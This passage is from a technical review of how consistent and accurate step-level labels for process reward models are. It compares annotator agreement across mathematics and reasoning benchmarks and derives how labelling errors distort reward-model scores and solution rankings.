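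Each of these calculations uses about 200 solutions, so 0.6% is about one solution. If both raters had flagged two of the solutions that only one of them flagged, the 0.09 would be nearly 0.3.

The kappa coefficients for the ten models run from −0.04 to 0.44, and six are below 0.12. The overall kappa of 0.34 is higher than most of these, probably in part because pooling models with different error rates raises kappa.

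The agreement coefficient is lowest for the model with the best result. Uesato and colleagues report that this model made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier work. The 3.4% is the average of the share that both raters flagged (0%) and the share that at least one rater flagged (6.8%). Even 6.8% would be about half the earlier figure, so the improvement over earlier work probably holds despite the disagreement. However, the disagreement is too large to support ranking this model above the next-best ones, at 3.5% and 3.7%.

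### Experts on competition problems

ProcessBench had much better-qualified labellers. Zheng and colleagues first gave each solution to three of their doctoral-level experts. If their labels differed, a fourth person labelled the solution, and then a fifth if necessary. The project kept a solution once three people agreed on its label. It discarded about 30% of solutions because five people did not reach that agreement.

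For the 3,400 solutions that remained, this is how often the first three experts agreed:

| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | First three agreed | Sound solutions | First three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 207 | 66.7% | 193 | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 594 | 59.4% | 406 | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 52.8% | 339 | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 759 | 47.8% | 241 | 80.1% |
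| All | 2,221 | 54% | 1,179 | 88% |

Weighting each percentage by its number of solutions gives 2,242 unanimous cases out of 3,400, or 66%. This excludes the discarded solutions, on which the first three experts did not agree. If the 3,400 are 70% of the solutions the experts received, the first three agreed on $0.70 \times 0.66$, or about 46%, of all the solutions.

Unanimity among three people is a stricter standard than agreement between two, because one of the three pairs still agrees after a two-to-one split. Any solution that the fourth expert settled must have started as a two-to-one split. The other disputed solutions could have started either that way or with three different labels, in which case no pair agreed. Agreement between pairs was therefore between 51% and 64% over all the solutions assigned.

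That is far below the 92% that DeepMind's labellers reached with the same kind of label. The much harder problems explain only part of the gap, because the same calculation gives 85% to 87% on the GSM8K solutions alone, even without adding back the discards. The DeepMind figure also excludes the four least consistent labellers.

Experts agreed less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones, partly because there is only one way to label a solution error-free, while a flawed Omni-MATH solution has an average of 8.6 steps that could be the first wrong one. Most of the disagreement on flawed solutions was probably about the error's location, since 1,700 of the 2,221 had a wrong final answer and the experts could see this from the reference. Within each column, agreement also falls steadily from grade-school to Olympiad problems. Even on sound solutions, which have no error to locate, the share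 without immediate agreement rises from 4% to 20%.

### What discarding does

Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more accurate if experts mostly make independent mistakes. It also leaves an easier set of solutions and makes the experts look more consistent than they were.

Suppose half of all solutions are easy, with each expert giving the right label 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each expert right 50% of the time. No two experts ever give the same wrong label. The first three experts then agree on 73% of the easy solutions and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 43% overall. The ProcessBench rule keeps 99% of the easy solutions but only 50% of the hard ones. The first three experts agreed on 57% of the solutions it keeps, and a third of those solutions are hard, down from half before filtering.

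These made-up numbers give a discard rate of 25% and a 14-point rise in unanimity, not far from the 30% and 20 points in ProcessBench. ProcessBench does not report discard rates by source, but the pattern in the table suggests that flawed Olympiad-level solutions were discarded most often. If so, the 47.8% for flawed Omni-MATH solutions overstates the original agreement more than the other figures do.

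The discards do not remove errors that the experts share. If three experts had agreed on a wrong label for 5% of the solutions assigned, those would make up about 7% of the solutions kept (5/70). Zheng and colleagues could detect one kind of shared error, where the experts found no mistake in a solution whose final answer was wrong. They removed these cases, which were under 1% of the total and mostly from the Olympiad-level sources. This check is not available when the final answer is right.

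### Difficulty with the error rate held fixed

Harder problems usually come with more errors, which makes it difficult to compare kappas between easier and harder problems. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for some of its data. Half of its machine-written mathematics questions are faulty in both an easier set based on GSM8K and a harder set based on MATH. Two trained annotators, from a pool of graduate students in science and engineering, judged each question. Fleiss' kappa for whether the question was correct was 0.88 on the easier set and 0.72 on the harder one.

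With errors in exactly half the questions, those kappas correspond to disagreement on about 6% and 14% of them. The same annotators also judged answers, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.76. Errors were more common in the answers to competition problems (37%, against 20% for grade-school problems), which by itself would tend to raise kappa. After allowing for this, disagreement rose from about 4% to 11%. For both questions and answers, moving from grade-school to competition mathematics more than doubled disagreement.

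These were judgements of whole questions and answers, and the project screened them heavily. Liang and colleagues excluded all work by annotators whose accuracy against the adjudicated labels fell below 90%. They also excluded items with several independent errors that annotators could not put in order. The absolute figures are therefore probably better than an ordinary project would get. The comparison between easy and hard material is more reliable because both sets went through the same screening.

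### Steps that depend on documents

Agreement can be much lower when the reasoning is about text. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had 13 annotators check answers to general-knowledge questions, with five people on each item. In one task, they judged whether each step followed from the earlier ones, assuming any facts in it were true. In the other, they compared the facts with Wikipedia paragraphs and chose between full support, partial support, contradiction and no support. Alpha was 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for facts, even after three pilot rounds.

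In the part of the data that the project recommends for evaluation, 15% of the logical steps are incorrect. At that rate, the logic alpha of 0.46 still means that two annotators agreed on roughly 86% of steps, about as often as DeepMind's raters did on solutions with correct final answers.

Jacovi and colleagues set aside any answer with a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. Answers averaged only 3.4 steps, but this rule excluded 18% of them. If disputes occurred independently across steps, disputes on about 6% of steps would be enough to exclude that many answers, so the rule also excluded many undisputed steps. Unlike the ProcessBench team, they published the disputed answers as a separate set, so other researchers can examine the disagreements.

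*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports far better agreement on a similar task, judging whether each step was faithful to a set of supplied documents. Two annotators with bachelor's degrees labelled each solution independently, and kappa was 0.82. The solutions were probably unusually difficult, because the project picked ones on which several language models had disagreed.

Both projects took some of their questions from MuSiQue, a collection that requires combining facts from several passages, so subject matter can't explain the whole gap. Annotators in the later project had a simpler task because they saw the same passages the model had used and answered yes or no. The earlier annotators worked with paragraphs that a search had found afterwards, and they could choose "partial support", an option that tends to produce disagreement.

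Pham and colleagues also removed unclear cases before anyone labelled a step. Many questions in their two exam-based sources concern hypothetical situations, for which faithfulness to a passage is poorly defined. An automatic filter dropped 65% of the questions from one source and 52% from the other. The annotators then decided whether each remaining solution suited the task. These precautions are sensible for a benchmark, but they mean that the agreement of 0.82 was measured on steps with a fairly clear answer.

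Annotators can disagree even when the criteria are carefully defined. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators rated steps separately for relevance, arithmetic, consistency and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely, which the paper tentatively attributes to differences in how people reason.

### Labellers who see the same hints

Early trials for AgentProcessBench, the dataset of tool-using agents, produced inconsistent labels on its more complex tasks, so Fan and colleagues gave annotators the official solution and three language models' labels for each step. Two experts then labelled all 8,509 steps independently. They agreed on 89.1%, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion.

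Shared material can raise agreement by helping both experts notice a real error or by leading both to accept the same wrong suggestion. Fan and colleagues told annotators to verify every step themselves, and the final labels match each model's on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the annotators didn't simply copy one model. But they may have relied on the suggestions for the steps where they were unsure, which are the ones that matter most.

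To test for this, a separate group relabelled 100 of the 1,000 records without seeing the models' labels. Their labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that showing annotators the models' labels mainly made the work easier and did not introduce much bias.

The result is reassuring about gross bias, but it doesn't show whether the hints helped or misled annotators, since either could have made the mismatch rise from 10.9% to 15.9%. It would be more informative to know whether the new labels were further from the models' suggestions than the old ones, and which group was right where the two differed. The 84% also doesn't measure how well people agree without hints, because two people who each match a set of labels on 84% of steps might match each other on as few as 68%.

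The 89.1% describes the experts' separate labels, so it may well understate the quality of the published labels, which include the outcome of their discussions. Pham and colleagues likewise measured agreement before a fifth person settled the disputes. The ProcessBench percentages have the opposite problem because they leave out solutions that were discarded over disputes. Discussion can also lead to the wrong label, for example if the more confident expert usually prevails, and this would not show up in any agreement figure.

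### Naming the error

Some projects ask labellers what kind of error a solution contains. Labellers usually agree on this a little less than on whether there is an error. In the GRACE project, kappa was 0.82 for whether there was an error and 0.75 for the kind of error. Liang and colleagues report kappas from 0.70 to 0.91 for types of error in answers.

Surprisingly, agreement between annotators dropped most for computational errors. These had the highest agreement of the three types on the easier answers, with a kappa of 0.91, but the lowest on the harder answers, at 0.70. Agreement on errors of logic hardly changed (0.80 and 0.78). One possible reason is the rule that a wrong initial equation counts as an error of logic and a later slip as one of computation, because it is harder to tell where the set-up ends in a long algebraic argument than in a one-line word problem.

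Teachers marking students' work agree with each other about as well as people annotating AI solutions do. In *MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025), three experts in mathematics education marked each of 4,048 handwritten solutions from six university students. Their agreement on the type of error was 0.78 (alpha). The paper does not report agreement on which line contained the error, so it can't show whether teachers would agree better on step labels than the people annotating AI solutions.

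One of their examples suggests that teachers face the same difficulty. A train overtakes another of equal length, and the student has to find the length of each. The student correctly works out that the faster train gains 400 metres, but gives that as the answer without halving it. Every equation is true, yet the last one is marked as the wrong step and the error is labelled a wrong operation or concept. A marker could easily have chosen another of the categories, "Incomplete answer".

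*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement on a different judgement, the purpose of each step. Two doctoral students in computer science gave each of 775 steps one or two labels from a list of 15 reasoning strategies, such as retrieving a fact or checking earlier work. They chose exactly the same labels for 51% of steps. Agreement rises to 83% if it also includes steps where one student's labels contained all of the other's.

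The labels were the same in both calculations. The looser rule favours people who give one label where a colleague gives two, as one of the students tended to do. Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.508 and 0.832, which are almost identical to the percentages and so imply chance agreement of about 1%. That seems too low, because a single strategy accounts for a quarter of the labels in their training data. However, this has a small effect on the result compared with the choice of matching rule.

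### The figures side by side

In the table, "about" marks a percentage calculated from a published coefficient and the share of errors in the data. The range for ProcessBench includes the discarded solutions.

| Project | Labellers per item | Judgement | Pairs that agree | Coefficient | Removed or shared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | 3 or more | First mistake in simple puzzles | not given | 0.979–0.998 | Tasks chosen for clear mistakes |
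| Uesato and colleagues, training | 2 | First major mistake, grade school | 92% | 0.915 | 4 of 21 labellers dropped |
| Uesato and colleagues, evaluation | 2 | Any mistake, right answers only | 87% | 0.34 | Reference solutions shared |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 to 5 | First error, up to Olympiad level | 51–64% | not given | Reference solutions shared |
| Liang and colleagues, easier answers | 2 | Whole answer correct | about 96% | 0.87 | Inaccurate annotators dropped |
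| Liang and colleagues, harder answers | 2 | Whole answer correct | about 89% | 0.76 | Inaccurate annotators dropped |
| Jacovi and colleagues | 5 | Step follows from earlier ones | about 86% | 0.46 | Pilot labels discarded |
| Pham and colleagues | 2 | Step faithful to documents | about 91% | 0.82 | Unsuitable questions and solutions removed |
| Fan and colleagues | 2 | Step correct, neutral or incorrect | 89% | 0.767 | Official solutions and models' labels shared |
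| Hsu and colleagues | 3 | Type of a student's error | not given | 0.78 | Faulty questions removed |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | Strategy used in a step | 51% exact, 83% overlapping | 0.51, 0.83 | Nothing reported |

Percentage agreement varies much less between projects than the agreement coefficients do. Two people judging whether something was correct agreed between 86% and 91% of the time, excluding judgements of exact locations and strategies, and the easier answers in MathDebugger. This range holds for grade-school arithmetic, competition answers, general knowledge and software agents, with labellers of quite different backgrounds. The projects' screening differs too much to treat the range as a general rule, but it is reasonable to expect two labellers to disagree on about one judgement in ten.

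How much that matters depends on how common errors are. The raters with a kappa of 0.34 flagged about 11% of solutions, while roughly 38% of steps were unfaithful in the project with a kappa of 0.82. When errors are as rare as in DeepMind's best models, disagreements on one solution in ten outnumber the errors that both labellers find.

For process supervision, human labels add the most on solutions with a correct answer but possibly flawed reasoning, and labellers have trouble agreeing on the errors in these solutions. Such errors are rare on easy problems, and labellers seldom flag the same ones. They are common on Olympiad problems, but experts often need a fourth or fifth opinion to agree on where the first error is.

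## Step labels checked against trusted answers

Two labellers who agree may both be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires gold labels, which researchers treat as the truth. Gold labels can come from experts, someone who settles disputes between labellers, errors that researchers plant in correct solutions, or a program that checks formal proofs. Each of these sources can also be wrong, in different ways.

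### How OpenAI screened its labellers

Lightman and colleagues used gold labels to choose and monitor the people who labelled PRM800K. Candidates for the second phase labelled 30 screening questions that the researchers had already labelled, and those who matched at least 75% of the gold labels could join. Each later round included 10 to 20 control problems, and the researchers removed labellers whose label quality fell. According to the paper, labellers received the control problems at random, but OpenAI states in its notes on the released data that every labeller received them.

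The 75% is the minimum score for joining the project, not an estimate of the accuracy of the finished labels. Most people who passed presumably scored higher, and OpenAI later used the control problems to remove some of the weaker labellers. If the comparison used all three ratings, some mismatches were also harmless, such as an Okay where the researchers had chosen Great. But the real work may have been harder than the test. OpenAI used its best PRM so far to choose the solutions for each new round, and most of them were wrong solutions that the PRM had rated highly.

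A 30-question test is also imprecise. If each question counts as one match or mismatch, the pass mark is 23 matches. Someone who matches the researchers on 70% of such questions in the long run has a 28% chance of passing, and someone who matches on 80% has a 24% chance of failing.

The control problems had even less power to detect unreliable labellers. Suppose a labeller gets 15 of them in a round, and the project drops anyone with four or more mismatches. A labeller who normally matches 90% of gold labels has a 6% chance of being dropped, and one whose match rate has fallen to 75% has a 54% chance. The second labeller would probably be dropped within two or three rounds, but the labels from those rounds might stay in the dataset.

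The labellers' average score on the control problems would indicate their accuracy much better than the pass mark does. The released data identifies the control problems, but its record format has no field for the gold labels, so nobody outside OpenAI can simply look up the score.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for subjects beyond mathematics, puts PRM800K's accuracy at around 80%. Its only source for this figure is a discussion on the dataset's GitHub page. Users there questioned the labels at least twice, and both discussions closed after three comments, according to Ecosyste.ms' index *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*. Zeng and colleagues presumably knew of no independent relabelling of PRM800K, or they would have cited it.

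The 80% could be the share of solutions with no wrong labels or the share of individual labels that are right. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, so if errors are independent, the first reading means that about 98% of individual labels are right, while the second means that only about 9% of solutions have no wrong labels. Zeng and colleagues compare the figure with their own estimate for whole solutions, which favours the first reading, but there is too little evidence for the figure to give it much weight under either reading.

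### Errors planted on purpose

Another way to get gold labels is to put errors into correct solutions, since whoever changes a step should know where the error is. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a redundant step. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. People scored 83.8 on it, while the best language models in the 2025 tests scored 68.8.

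The human score comes from three volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent. Song and colleagues drew 50 solutions from each of nine categories, and each volunteer judged three categories, or 150 solutions. No two volunteers judged the same solution, so the results can't show how much people's judgments differ. Scores for the categories with planted flaws range from 80.2 to 86.1, and differences this small may reflect who judged which category.

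The 83.8 is a weighted combination of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps, not the percentage of steps that people labelled correctly. About 16% of the steps in the benchmark are wrong. If the two scores were weighted equally, a person who missed 30% of the wrong steps and marked 4% of the correct steps as wrong would score 84 but label 92% of all steps correctly.

One category has no planted errors and consists of alternative correct solutions to the same problems. The volunteer who judged it scored 96.2. If that is an ordinary F1 score for correct steps, this person marked about 7% of the steps as wrong. Some of those flags may have been justified, because another language model wrote the solutions and the filter used to remove bad ones may have missed some.

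The labels on planted errors can be wrong too. Song and colleagues print a solution that has to find this product:

$$\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right)$$

The first seven steps correctly reduce it to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$, which equals 1/8. The planted error begins in step 8.

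| Step | Content, in short | Gold label | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Proposes the formula for a sum of sines | wrong | No use here, since the problem has a product |
| 9 | States that formula | wrong | Yes |
| 10 | Applies it to $\pi/8$ and $3\pi/8$ | wrong | Yes |
| 11 | Simplifies the angles | wrong | Yes |
| 12 | Evaluates the result as $2 \cdot 1 \cdot \sqrt{2}/2$ | wrong | No |
| 13 | Simplifies this to $\sqrt{2}$ | wrong | Not as a value of the sum |
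| 14 | Notes that this does not help with the product | wrong | Yes |
| 15 | Concludes that the answer is 1/8 | wrong | Yes, but the preceding steps don't show it |
| 16 | Notes that the mistake did not change the answer | correct | Yes |

Four of the eight steps labeled "wrong" (9, 10, 11 and 14) are true. One of the tested models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, accepted three of them as correct and lost marks for it. A person who checked the trigonometry carefully would have lost marks too. The labels make more sense if "wrong" includes steps that pursue a useless idea, but step 14 would still be hard to fault, because it points out that the idea is useless.

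Song and colleagues had five volunteers review the planted errors in 10% of the benchmark, and the volunteers approved over 92% of the changes. They judged whether each rewritten solution was plausible and contained the intended kind of error, not whether each step had the right label. The benchmark could therefore still contain many cases like steps 9 to 11.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. GPT-4o changed these solutions to fit a list of error types, whereas the errors in PRM800K's second phase were a solver's own mistakes, which a PRM often missed. The human score is evidence that people with a general education can find many planted errors. It is not an estimate of how well PRM800K's labellers performed, because they passed an entrance test and worked on different errors.

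### People checking machine labels

When a language model writes the step labels, researchers often check a sample by hand. For *VersaPRM*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct looked for the first bad step in each of 84,098 solutions to multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. Its prompt included the right answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps based on OpenAI's. For each of 30 questions, Zeng and colleagues then checked one solution the model had labelled correct and two it had labelled flawed. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones.

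These are the shares of each label that people accepted, not the model's error rates. The error rates also depend on how often the model used each label, which was 36,935 times for "correct" and 47,163 times for "flawed". If the reviewers were always right, and each "flawed" label they rejected belonged to a sound solution, the model passed about 16% of flawed solutions and rejected about 31% of sound ones. Both figures are rough. The 83% is based on only 30 solutions and has a 95% interval from about 66% to 93%.

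The audit also shows that the labels depended on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions and the right answer, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions originally labelled correct, but only from 70% to 62% on the others.

The hand check in *PRO-Step* was also small. People agreed with 84% of a language model's step labels on 50 solutions. Solutions in that project averaged 3.5 steps, so the check covered roughly 175 steps. The model labelled 64% of all steps in the training data good. If the people labelled about the same share good, they and the model would have agreed on 54% of steps by chance, and kappa would be about 0.65.

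*PRO-Step* also reports a kappa of 0.12 for reasoning steps, but this measures agreement between two language models, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7, with no human labels involved. The models' kappa was 0.61 across all 500 samples and 0.82 on final answers. Only about 50 of the samples were reasoning steps, so the 0.12 is imprecise. The paper attributes the low agreement to the difficulty of judging whether a passage of thinking adds new and useful information. That seems plausible, since human labellers also have trouble judging whether a correct step makes progress.

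An October 2026 audit in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined step labels that had already passed a filter. The solver reads a faulty program and writes a test that exposes the bug. Each step got a Monte Carlo label and a second label from a language model, and the researchers kept a solution only if the two labels matched on every step, which removed 58% of the solutions. They then inspected 450 step labels in 150 held-out examples and changed 46 of them (10%).

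The held-out labels seem likely to have passed the same filter. If they did, at least some of the 46 were errors shared by two quite different methods, sampled continuations and a language model's judgement. Both can favour a step that looks reasonable and usually leads to a good result.

### Reviewing a label or starting afresh

The 10% in that audit probably underestimates the error rate, because the researchers were correcting existing labels, and a reviewer who sees a label tends to accept it when the case is unclear. In blind relabelling, the reviewer judges the step without seeing the existing label, and the two labels are compared afterwards.

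Blind relabeling and review can give very different error rates for the same labels. Suppose 15% of a set of binary labels are wrong. A person who relabels the steps without seeing the existing labels, and who independently gets 10% of steps wrong, will disagree with 22% of the labels ($0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.1$). This overstates the error rate because it includes the person's own mistakes. If the same person instead reviews the existing labels, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones, they will change about 10% of the labels. This understates the error rate because they miss 40% of the wrong labels.

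Neither *VersaPRM* nor *PRO-Step* states whether the reviewers could see the machine's labels. If they could, the true agreement may be lower than 83%, 70% and 84%. In all three audits, the reviewers were members of the research team, who knew the labelling rules well but had an interest in the result.

Resolving disagreements between labellers also leaves in place any error that both made. Uesato and colleagues had two people label each of the 162 solutions (913 steps) in their validation set, then resolved the disagreements themselves. If labellers disagreed as often as they did on the training data, only about 13 solutions needed resolving. The gold labels for the other 149 or so are those the two labellers agreed on.

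These audits all treat human judgement as the truth, so none of them measures how accurate people are. As machine labellers improve, human mistakes will account for a larger share of the disagreements, so a third opinion on disputed steps will become more important.

### Labels from a proof checker

Formal proof checking avoids some of this dependence on human judgement. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a system that pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference. If Lean accepts all the lines, the system labels every step "correct". If Lean rejects a line, the system labels that step and all later ones "incorrect" and names the type of error. In one example, a proof needs a number $n$ larger than an arbitrary $N$ but sets $n = 1$. Lean rejects the line in step 4 meant to justify this, so the system labels steps 4 and 5 "incorrect".

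When Lean accepts a line, the formal statement follows from what came before it, provided the translation added no unproved assumptions. Tiredness and persuasive wording don't affect Lean's check. A labeller could overlook the missing 20 points in the test-score problem, but Lean would reject that step.

A rejected line is much weaker evidence that the written step is wrong. Another example in *LeanPRM* uses the fact that $x - y$ always divides $x^m - y^m$ (with $x = 7$, $y = 3$ and $m = 2$, 4 divides 40). The mathematics is sound, but the Lean line refers to the theorem in a form that the installed version of Lean's library does not accept, so the step gets the label "incorrect", with the error type "theorem misapplication".

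One remedy would be to label a step wrong only if Lean can prove it false, and to leave it unlabelled if Lean can prove neither the step nor its negation. This would give fewer but more trustworthy labels. It would also miss true statements with bad justifications, which some projects want to count as errors.

Lean can also accept the translation of a wrong step. In the problem about Alice's and Bob's bags, the solver counted five ways for the bags to match because there are five colours. Lean will accept a line that states only that there are five colours, because that is true. It can detect that there are ten ways only if the translation describes the two exchanges of balls. A translator that understands the problem might also correct the mistake without noting it, and the wrong step would then get a good label.

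Small technical choices in translation can also turn a true step into a false one. The equation $3 - 5 + 5 = 3$ is true, but it becomes false in Lean if the translator declares the numbers to be natural numbers. These have no negative values, so Lean evaluates $3 - 5$ as 0 and the left side as 5. Even with a proof checker, someone still has to check that the translation is faithful to the original step.

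Formal labels can also follow a different rule from human ones. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while annotators for ProcessBench counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the validity of the solution. The paper suggests this difference explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly. At three points in training, there were 158, 236 and 379 cases where the verifier flagged a step before the human-labelled error.

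This pattern fits the explanation, but a verifier trained on sound steps that Lean rejected for technical reasons would also flag too early. Some of the early flags may also be correct, marking errors that the human experts overlooked. The jump from 236 to 379 took only 50 training updates on the same data, so the verifier's strictness was not very stable. As the paper notes, an audit of the early flags would settle which explanation is right. It would also be a good way to look for human errors in ProcessBench, since each flag identifies a specific step for an expert to re-examine.

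Human step labels include many judgements that formal proof cannot check. Lean can prove that 20! has 19 digits and that it has the prime factorisation given earlier. But it cannot determine that only the factorisation helps to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, or whether a reader would need pencil and paper to verify the factorisation. Formal labels could therefore test whether PRM800K's labellers recognised false statements, but not whether they used Great, Okay and Bad as OpenAI intended.

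### When the solution is beyond the labeller

When a labeller passes a step, the label doesn't show whether they understood the step and judged it correct, or couldn't follow it and merely found no error. OpenAI let labellers flag steps they did not know how to label and give up on problems that took too long. It reports that labellers rarely used the flag. This may mean they nearly always understood the steps, but people often don't notice when they have failed to understand an argument.

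Control problems provide little information about how accurately labellers judge steps they can't follow, because researchers can write gold labels only for solutions they understand themselves. Suppose labellers are right on 95% of the steps they can follow and 65% of the rest, which make up a fifth of the data. Their overall accuracy is 89%, but the project will measure 95% if they can follow all the control problems.

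Reference solutions let labellers judge steps they couldn't judge alone, but are little help if the solver took a different approach. Research-level problems may have no reference solution.

Planted errors and proof checkers are more promising here because neither requires the labeller to solve the problem. If a correct solution is available, a researcher can change a sign in it and know that the new step is false, however hard the problem is. With a proof checker, a person only has to confirm that a line of Lean expresses the same claim as the written step, which can be much easier than judging whether the claim is true. But that person must read Lean well, and a long solution may need hundreds of these comparisons.

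Neither method helps judge whether a step is useful. Someone who couldn't solve the problem often can't tell a promising step from a dead end, and Lean accepts both if they are true.

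## How labelling errors pass into a reward model

If we know how often labellers make each kind of mistake, we can calculate what a process reward model (PRM) will learn from their labels. Error rates that look harmless for single steps can make the model rank a worse solution above a better one, and one kind of error can do much more damage than another that is equally common.

### What the model learns

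Consider a group of steps that a PRM cannot tell apart, and let $q$ be the true probability that a step in the group is correct. (The PRM's own score, earlier written $q_t$, is $s$ here.) The labellers have a false alarm rate $a$ and a miss rate $b$. A step gets the label "correct" if it is correct and the labeller passes it, which has probability $(1-a)q$, or if it is wrong and the labeller misses the error, which has probability $b(1-q)$. The total is

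$$r = (1-a)q + b(1-q) = b + (1-a-b)q$$

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to minimise log loss. If labellers accept a fraction $r$ of steps of a certain kind, and the PRM gives each of those steps a score of $s$, the average loss is $-r\log s-(1-r)\log(1-s)$. This is lowest where its slope with respect to $s$ is zero, which happens when $r/s=(1-r)/(1-s)$, so $s=r$. The PRM therefore learns how often labellers accept such steps rather than how often the steps are correct.

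Suppose labellers mark 3% of correct steps as wrong and miss 40% of subtle errors. A reward model trained to predict their labels would then give a certainly correct step a score of 0.97 instead of 1, and a subtle error 0.40 instead of 0. A 40% miss rate is plausible for errors that even experts disagree about, though it would be very high for arithmetic slips.

The derivation assumes that each step has one right label, that the PRM is flexible enough to fit the acceptance rate of every kind of step, and that the steps it scores later resemble the ones it trained on. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the formula also holds when error rates differ from item to item.

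More data does not bring the score of 0.40 closer to 0. With 100 labels on subtle errors, the share labelled "correct" has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to half a point, but the share stays near 40%. New labels from the same people would not reveal the problem either, because the PRM would predict them very well.

Noise also makes learning slower. For steps that are correct half the time, estimating $q$ to a given precision takes about 2.7 times as many labels with these error rates as with perfect ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, calculated the effect on individual training updates when labels flip at random with probability $\eta$. The average squared size of an update, for a model that already knows the true probabilities, is proportional to

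$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$$

If a step is certainly correct, the variance of its label is zero with perfect labels and about 0.05 when 5% of labels are flipped at random, so training keeps changing the model's predictions on steps it has already learned. If a step is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, the variance is 0.25 in both cases.

Labelling errors also change what the usual cut-off of 0.5 means. In the example, a step that scores 0.5 has only a 0.18 probability of being correct, so accepting every step above 0.5 lets through many that are probably wrong. The right cut-off is $(1-a+b)/2$, or 0.685 in the example. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, proves this result for classifiers in general.

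### From steps to solutions

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all steps and add up to less than 1, the score rises with $q$, so the PRM still ranks single steps correctly. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that a model trained to rank correct items above wrong ones has the same optimum with noisy labels as with clean ones.

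That guarantee does not hold when step scores are multiplied. A sound 35-step solution with each step scored 0.97 gets $0.97^{35}$, or 0.34. A five-step solution with one subtle error scored 0.40, and four steps that are fine when judged on their own, gets $0.97^4 \times 0.40$, or 0.35. Best-of-N selection by product would therefore choose the flawed solution. With perfect labels, the sound solution would score 1 and the flawed one 0.

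Multiplication turns the false alarm rate into a charge on every step. With these rates, 30 correct steps lower the product as much as one subtle error does. In general the number is $\log b/\log(1-a)$:

| False alarm rate | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 40% | Miss rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 229 steps | 91 steps | 51 steps |
| 3% | 76 steps | 30 steps | 17 steps |
| 10% | 22 steps | 9 steps | 5 steps |

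Cutting false alarms from 3% to 1% improves the product more than cutting misses from 40% to 10%, even though the second cut is much larger in percentage points.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score removes the penalty for length. The sound solution gets 0.97 and the flawed one 0.40, however long they are. But this method is reliable only if no correct step gets a very low score. Suppose 2% of correct steps are of a type that labellers usually flag, such as true statements with too little explanation, and the PRM scores these 0.35. A sound 35-step solution then has a 51% chance of containing at least one, which would put it below the flawed solution again.

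Averaging the step scores is also common. Eight of the ten PRMs in a best-of-8 comparison by Xie and colleagues do this. The mean does not penalize longer solutions, but a single error affects it less when there are more steps. One subtle error lowers the mean by 0.11 in a five-step solution and by 0.016 in a 35-step solution.

Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and scoring it by the minimum. This is likely in part because solutions to the same problem seldom differ in length by a factor of seven, so the product's penalty for length largely cancels when they are compared.

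### One false alarm, many wrong labels

The calculations so far treat each step label as a separate judgement. Under DeepMind's rule, where every step from the first flag onwards counts as incorrect, one false alarm spoils all the labels after it. In a sound solution, step $t$ keeps its "correct" label only if the labeller has flagged nothing up to that point, which has probability $0.97^t$ with a 3% false alarm rate. The expected share of wrong labels in a ten-step solution is

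$$1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}0.97^t = 0.15$$

In sound ten-step solutions, a 3% false alarm rate per step makes 15% of the labels wrong. In 20-step solutions, it makes 26% wrong. The errors are concentrated in a minority of solutions, since about 74% of the ten-step solutions have no wrong labels and the rest average almost six each.

The rule also turns one missed error into several wrong labels. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is a subtle one in step 4, and the later steps follow correctly from it. A labeller who misses it will probably mark the later steps correct too, though they are all incorrect under the rule. With the same two error rates, 25% of the labels in this solution are wrong on average.

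If the project discards everything after the flag, as PRM800K does, only 3% of the remaining labels in the sound solution are wrong. It loses about 12% of the labels, mostly from late steps, but this seems worthwhile for solutions that really are sound.

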